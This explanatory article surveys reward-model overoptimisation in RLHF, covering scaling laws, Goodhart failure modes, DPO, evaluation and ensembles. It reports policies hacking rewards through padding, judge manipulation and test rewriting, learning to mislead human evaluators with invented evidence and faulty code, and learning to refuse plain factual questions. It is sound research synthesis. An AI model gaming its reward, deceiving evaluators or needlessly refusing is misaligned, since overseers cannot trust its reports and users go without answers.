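# The arms race between reward models and the policies that exploit them in RLHF

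## How RLHF works and why policies come to exploit the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which responses are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as tone, tact, helpfulness and the right level of detail. The release of ChatGPT made the method famous, and it remains a standard stage in building chat models. Asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, so developers train the language model using a second model, called the reward model, that predicts which responses people would prefer. Where those predictions are wrong, training pushes the language model to exploit the errors. Developers then repair the reward model and train again, but the new round of training exposes other errors.

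### From preferences to a policy

RLHF starts with a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on example answers. The model acts as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and this starting version is called the *reference policy*. RLHF changes those probabilities in three steps.

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the method's statistics, that this is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions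 change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and the data record only the choice, not the reason for it.

Next, developers fit the reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it until its scores agree with people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the two:

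P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. The formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to people's actual choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

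Last, an *optimiser* pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. With reinforcement learning, the usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely have produced. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), though this doesn't establish how much protection it provides.

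This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because of the exponential, a small error in the reward can cause a large change in probability. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reward model overrates one of them by half a point. It then predicts that people would choose the overrated response 62% of the time instead of 50%, which is a modest error. But with β at 0.1, that error makes the overrated response 148 times more likely relative to the other than it should be.

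*Best-of-n* sampling, the other common optimiser, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 nats for sixty thousand. The method stays close to the reference policy, but it still selects for whatever the reward model overrates.

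### Why optimisation finds the errors

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a number that training raises as a stand-in for what people want. To measure the gap between the two without the expense of repeatedly asking people, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Optimising past the point where the gold reward starts to fall is called *overoptimisation*.

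Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy past the turning point earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track quality.

Answer length shows how that happens. Suppose people compared answers of between 50 and 300 words, and the longer answer was usually better because it covered more of the question. A reward model can fit those choices well by adding a point for every hundred words. It goes on adding points past 300 words because no comparison covers those lengths. If a policy that writes 200-word answers is optimised against this reward model, moving to 300 words raises both the score and the quality. Moving from 300 to 600 words adds three more points but only pads the answer. Training still pushes the policy to 600 words or beyond, because the highest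 scores are at lengths where no human judgement corrected the reward model.

Real models do this. Gao and colleagues mention that their optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In an experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on a benchmark of difficult user requests. A variant that rescaled the reward to account for length produced answers of comparable or better quality that averaged 1,178 tokens.

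*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) writes the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, r = U + ε. The gradient that updates the policy then splits into a part that raises U and a part that raises ε. The optimiser receives only their sum, so it pushes the policy toward overestimated outputs just as it does toward better ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason why policies so often end up raising the error instead of the utility, which is that padding or an authoritative tone is easier to produce than better reasoning. A way of raising the proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called an *exploit*, and the practice is called *reward hacking*.

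### Noise, extrapolation and manipulation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later sorted the ways this happens into four kinds, three of which matter most for reward models.

*Regressional* failure occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will not be as good as their height suggests. Gao and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. On average, the share of a proxy gain that is also a gain in gold reward is then Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, a two-point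 gain in proxy reward brings a one-point gain in gold reward. Since the gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises, this kind of noise cannot explain the decline seen in the experiments.

*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy is accurate within some range and optimisation pushes the policy outside it, as with the 600-word answer. The policy's responses become *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the examples on which the reward model trained. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to account for most of the fall in gold reward. It is harder to foresee than noise because the proxy can look accurate right up to the edge of the range.

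In *adversarial* failure the policy works on the scorer itself. An example is a response that talks a *judge*, a language model that grades by generating text, into a high mark whatever the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 too weak for this, and warned that their measurements might not carry over to models that could do it. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could list manipulation of judges and the rewriting of software tests as typical patterns of exploitation. (The remaining kind is *causal*: length and quality may both come from having more to say, in which case adding length adds no quality. In practice it looks much like the regressional kind.)

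### One turn of the cycle

A new round of the arms race begins when somebody notices an exploit. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its judge favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections made before reinforcement learning often failed to stop answers from growing longer during it. The team therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began to exploit this preference.

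The next step is repair. *ARES* (2026), a method for repairing both models, starts with the reward model because its scores guide what the policy learns next. Retraining the policy alone would reinforce the old behaviour because the scores would still be faulty, while repairing the reward model alone would leave the policy's behaviour unchanged.

The policy then trains against the repaired reward, and a new exploit appears. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a public reward model with a penalty subtracted for every token. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale up to 1, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence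 and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes. It probably did so by discouraging hedging, since phrases such as "I am not certain" use tokens and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Shorter answers may account for some of the lost accuracy, but brevity alone does not explain why confidence rose as accuracy fell. The experiment used one small model with a hand-set penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

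Developers can easily miss such a swap because they usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can, in general, distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved. The difference appears only in the retrained policy's responses. Gauthier and colleagues describe the same pattern over many rounds: by the time retraining corrects one overestimate, the policy has moved on to regions where the reward model is still uncalibrated.

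OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its widely used models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* puts the rise in mentions of "goblin" at 175%. The source was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that the signal scored answers with creature words above similar answers without them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the pattern to other responses. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it showed the same pattern. The exploit was harmless, but a harmful one would have taken as long to trace.

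### What it would mean for the cycle to end

Proposals for ending the cycle fall into three groups. The first aims to build reward models with fewer errors, such as larger models, *ensembles* that combine the scores of several models, models that ignore superficial features like length, and judges that reason before they score. The second gathers more data where the errors are. *Iterated RLHF* collects new preferences on the current policy's responses in every round, while *adversarial training* searches for inputs that fool the reward model and adds them to its training data. The third limits how much the policy can exploit the errors that will remain. These *conservative objectives* discount reward where the reward model is unreliable or where the policy has drifted far, and the KL penalty is the simplest of them.

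One possible measure of success is whether the cycle *converges*, meaning that another round of training returns the same policy and retraining the reward model on that policy's responses leaves the scores unchanged. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. For a simple linear reward model, Gauthier and colleagues identify an equilibrium that falls short of the best outcome. In their small simulations with neural networks, the policy was most likely to drift away from what people want when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent it. Wang and colleagues also warn that the policy and evaluator can settle on shared blind spots. In such a state, no new exploit would appear because the old one would have become permanent. To be useful, convergence must also produce a final policy whose gold reward is close to the best attainable.

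A cycle that *slows down* still produces new exploits, but each does less harm than the last or takes more optimisation to reach. That could be enough in practice, since a developer can stop training before the policy reaches them. The cycle *goes on without end* if new exploits do as much damage as the ones they replace, or if policies gain capability faster than reward models improve.

Lambert holds that overoptimisation is a problem "RLHF can never fully solve", because the reward is itself a learned model. This is a good reason to expect some error in every reward model, but it doesn't establish how large the error is or how much optimisation it takes for a policy to exploit it. Those two quantities determine whether the arms race slows or never ends.

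## How exploitation grows with optimisation and shrinks with better reward models

Two years before Gao and colleagues used a gold model, another OpenAI team observed overoptimisation using human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some lightly against the reward model and others much harder. Labellers compared the output with the summaries already in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell further and further short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

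An experiment like this can show that a peak exists, but finding out what determines its position takes many more measurements, which the cheaper gold model makes practical.

### The 2022 laws

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. It labelled the 100,000 pairs by always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of nearly all the reinforcement learning because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward in their setup. They also shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and expressed gold reward in standard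 deviations.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten responses, but out of a hundred it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy reward of the top response rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Gold reward varies a lot on single prompts, and for this one it was back up to 0.55 at 30,000 samples, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

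To describe that curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the reference policy. (KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.) With R for the gain in gold reward, they found one equation for each optimiser:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

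The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both are fitted to the measurements. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient β in the previous section.

Gao and colleagues chose these equations after trying several, which is some reason for doubt, because many equations with two adjustable parameters can fit a hump-shaped curve. The best-of-n law has stronger support. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new measurements well. Support for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the equation. This law also can't hold very close to the start of the curve, where its slope is infinite. They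 found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward.

### Where the peak lies

Both peaks follow from setting the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with height α² / (4β).

At twice that distance, the gold reward returns to its starting value, and beyond it the selected responses are worse than the reference policy's.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at

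d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β times that d.

Here the gold reward returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, where it has risen by one standard deviation. By the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to about n = 147. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to d = 4, or 16 nats, and is twice as high. Reaching it takes about 24 million samples per prompt, which is impractical, so overoptimisation is no longer a problem for any practical use of best-of-n. The peak still exists for any β above zero.

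These sample counts are minimums. Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, but it can be far off when repeats are common. For example, if a model has just two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

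With reinforcement learning, the peak is even more sensitive to β, because β sits inside an exponential. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, again invented values, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and halving β moves it to about 400. But reinforcement learning also moves the policy away from its starting point far more easily. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n. Going from 4 nats to 16 takes about 160,000 times as many samples with best-of-n but only about twice as many steps with reinforcement learning, so a developer can overshoot the peak by letting a run continue.

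KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two optimisers. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL for the same gain in reward, perhaps because some of its changes to the policy don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

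They also suggest which kind of Goodhart failure each coefficient captures. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. Noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly, so the difference between the proxy's slope and α would be regressional failure. The β term, which bends the curve downwards, would be mostly extremal failure, as responses leave the range in which the proxy was accurate. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiments did not test it by varying the failures separately. If it is right, removing noise from a reward model makes the gold reward rise faster, and making the model more reliable on unfamiliar responses delays the decline.

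### Bigger reward models, more data, bigger policies

As the proxy reward model gets larger, β falls smoothly and roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, α barely changes with the proxy's size, so the whole improvement comes from the lower β. The trend is regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes.

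More data also helps, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better. Surprisingly, larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup.

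Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, even if one reached that loss through more data and the other through greater size. If so, developers could use an ordinary accuracy test to judge how robust a reward model is. They could also use Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation results to roughly compare the benefits of more data and a larger model. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

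In the 2022 experiments, a larger policy was no better at finding the reward model's errors. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation only because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the result as "weak dependence" on policy size, alongside a later result, on methods without a separate reward model, in which the larger policy overoptimised less. Neither comparison involves a policy capable of manipulating its scorer.

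### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean equation for how α and β change with the amount of data. That left open a question every developer faces, which is how far to push a policy when the reward model has learned from a certain number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, in nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows like

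√min(log M, K).

The derivation starts from a much simpler problem, in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. A developer has to pick a good response using only M comparisons, some of which may be wrong. Two things limit how well the developer can do.

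The KL budget is one limit on how much reward a policy can gain. If the starting policy's responses are independent of the rewards, staying within K nats of it is roughly like choosing the best of e^K random responses. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of that many lies about σ√(2K) above the average. The proof gets the same figure from a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why gold reward at first rises in proportion to d = √K, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

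The other limit is how much the developer knows about the responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so picking one of them brings only an average reward. The best option is therefore the best of those 2pM, and its expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower limit applies. Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to it by taking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to rank them, and choosing the highest-ranked response the KL budget allows. When the budget and the data are both large, this method gets within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy comparisons lower the guaranteed gain at small scales but don't change the form of the law, because a response's share of wins still reveals its rank once there are enough comparisons.

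The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy keep changing after it has used all of that information. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to distinguish the two for this proxy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better than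 log M. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. This is strong evidence that gains grow about as slowly as a logarithm, but much weaker evidence for the square root.

The 2026 law replaces only part of the 2022 laws. The 2022 laws describe the whole curve for one reward model, including its rise and fall. The 2026 law describes how the peak of that curve gets higher with more data, and its own curve flattens past the limit, where the 2022 curves turn down. This difference comes from the simplified problem that Aouad and colleagues study. The proxy in their proof is the best estimate anyone could form from the comparisons. Such an estimate is right on average, so optimising it too far brings no benefit but does no harm. The fall occurs because a trained reward model gives some unfamiliar responses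 scores they don't deserve, and the theory has no equivalent of this.

The real gold rewards they examined were also skewed rather than normal, so the law works better than its assumptions would suggest. They have yet to test it on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. (Their second optimiser, which reweights a fixed pool of responses, only approximates such a policy.)

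Whether the gold reward falls or goes flat also depends on how a developer trains. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty on policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and saw the gold reward level off. They measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that came without a matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. By the end of training it was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. So exploitation kept growing, but mostly by raising the proxy reward without lowering the gold reward. The share was smaller when the reward model had more training data. With best-of-64, it fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

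### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. They rearrange the exact solution of the RLHF objective so that a response's reward equals the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses, so developers can train the policy directly on people's choices, and the policy also serves as its own reward model.

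Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not eliminate overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well. When the methods allowed the policy to drift far from its starting point, the best model often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised most. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences,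 which had seemed a possible guide to robustness in 2022, had little or no relation to the quality of the policy.

Their explanation starts from how loosely the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose the data contain two responses, and people preferred each of them once. The training loss is lowest when the policy gives both the same probability. A policy can do this by splitting its probability evenly between them, but also by giving both zero and putting everything on a third response that nobody has judged. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, add that DPO's built-in regularisation approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference policy, and weakens as the policy drifts, which is when it is needed.

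### Gold models and real people

Gao and colleagues name the main limitation of their method, which is that a gold model can reveal the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The riddle about the holes illustrates this second gap. The response that brought the gold reward back up to 0.55 was about a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The sponge answer had scored 0.48, so the curve showed the pothole answer as an improvement.

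Some of a gold model's errors come from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Brian Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data, and the models' scores still reflected different values. A proxy and a gold model that share a base may therefore share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error scores well on both. In the 2022 experiments, both were GPT-3 models. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model to judge Qwen proxies, which makes shared errors less likely.

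Average reward can also miss behaviour that few people would want. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward on ordinary prompts held steady, but separate tests revealed problems. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, the reference policies already invented details 83% and 95% of the time, and training against one proxy raised this to 97% and 100%. Training against another proxy cut the inventions sharply but taught the policies to avoid answering. They left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Neither reward model could check facts. One happened to favour confident detail and the other the appearance of diligence, and the policies learned to produce whichever was rewarded.

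A gold model is also more consistent than people are. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of simulated feedback as a substitute for human feedback, Yann Dubois and colleagues trained policies on real people's preferences and had people evaluate them. Quality rose and then fell, as in the summarisation work. When GPT-4 supplied the preferences instead, quality did not fall. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem, but its choices varied much less than people's. The fall returned when Dubois and colleagues used thirteen different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Noise isn't necessary for overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels, but clean labels can make a method look safer than it would be with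 people. The human experiments support the shape of the 2022 curves but don't provide values of α and β for human judgement.

Many researchers worry more that optimisation may change how well people can judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known right answers. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After the question-answering policy was trained against a reward model built from general chat preferences, evaluators accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. For programming, where the reward was passing two simple tests of the kind evaluators wrote themselves, the increase was 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in either case. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% on the questions,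 and by 18.3 points on the programs. The policies had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty code that passed the checks people usually make. A gold model trained on these evaluators' verdicts would also have given the policies higher scores.

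## Ensembles and reward models built to ignore superficial features

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, and most benchmarks report this figure. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A reward model that scores the better response a hundredth of a point higher is as accurate as one that scores it a whole point higher, yet a policy learns much faster from the larger gap.

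### Why the most accurate reward model may not be the best teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its *reward variance*, the variance of its scores across the responses that a policy is likely to give. Accuracy governs whether raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward, and variance governs how quickly the policy learns. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it, so the adjustments are tiny when all the likely responses have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3) as the variance v shrinks.

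Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability, and two perfectly accurate reward models score them. If the first model scores the better response a full point higher, the reward variance is 0.25. If the second scores it only a hundredth of a point higher, the variance is 0.000025, and the minimum training time in the theorem is about 22 times longer. A very inaccurate reward model can train the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. If it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else, the policy soon learns to produce that response, even if the model ranks all the others wrongly. The proof of this uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

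To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold reward and trained five proxies on its labels. The proxies differed in how many of their training responses came from the policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. For comparison, the team made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which kept its ranking of responses but shrank the gaps between them, giving it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The proxies ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63.

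Policies trained on the compressed copy gained gold reward much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation means little because one of the few reward models compared was built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

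The proxies lost their advantage with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner than it did for policies trained on it directly, and sometimes fell. A reward model with high variance but low accuracy also speeds up exploitation. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward but, because of its low accuracy, not in gold reward. The best reward model depended on the policy, because a reward model's scores may be well spread out over one policy's responses but bunched together over another's.

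Benchmark accuracy therefore only loosely predicts policy quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. This was also an easy test, because the ten models differed only in label noise, while developers choose between reward models that also differ in size, data and base model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamish Ivison's team in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

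### Combining several reward models

If the k models in an ensemble give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, developers can combine them by taking

the mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

the worst case: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is across the models' scores for one response, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when λ is 0.5.

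| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Padded answer that fools one model | 0.6, 0.5, 3.1 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Padded answer that fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Averaging the reward models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, because a single large error is enough to raise the average. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, ranks the sound answer higher. But the answer that all three models overrate ranks first under every rule, and the penalty barely lowers its score because the models' scores are close together.

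Taking the minimum score across an ensemble also requires the models to share a zero point. Training fixes only the differences between scores, so one model may score the answers to a prompt at around 0 and another at around 10. The minimum would then always come from the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

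Early results with ensembles were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

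With best-of-n sampling, no overoptimisation appeared when responses were scored by the ensemble's lowest reward or with a penalty for disagreement among its members, even at 12,500 samples. Using the mean reward still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest reward or the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's gains.

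Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained T5, an open language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into a reward model five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Their accuracy on familiar responses therefore did little to predict how they would score the responses that optimisation selects.

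Reward models from separate pretraining runs varied more, which made ensembles of them more useful than ensembles whose members shared a run. In best-of-n summarisation, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the reference policy's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell for policies trained against many of the single reward models and many of the ensembles with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, they fell only for ensembles of the smallest reward models. These results may be too favourable, because the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, showed more exploitation.

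### Why agreement is weak evidence

Some exploits succeeded against every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries had been only slightly longer than rejected ones, and they copied much more of the source text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

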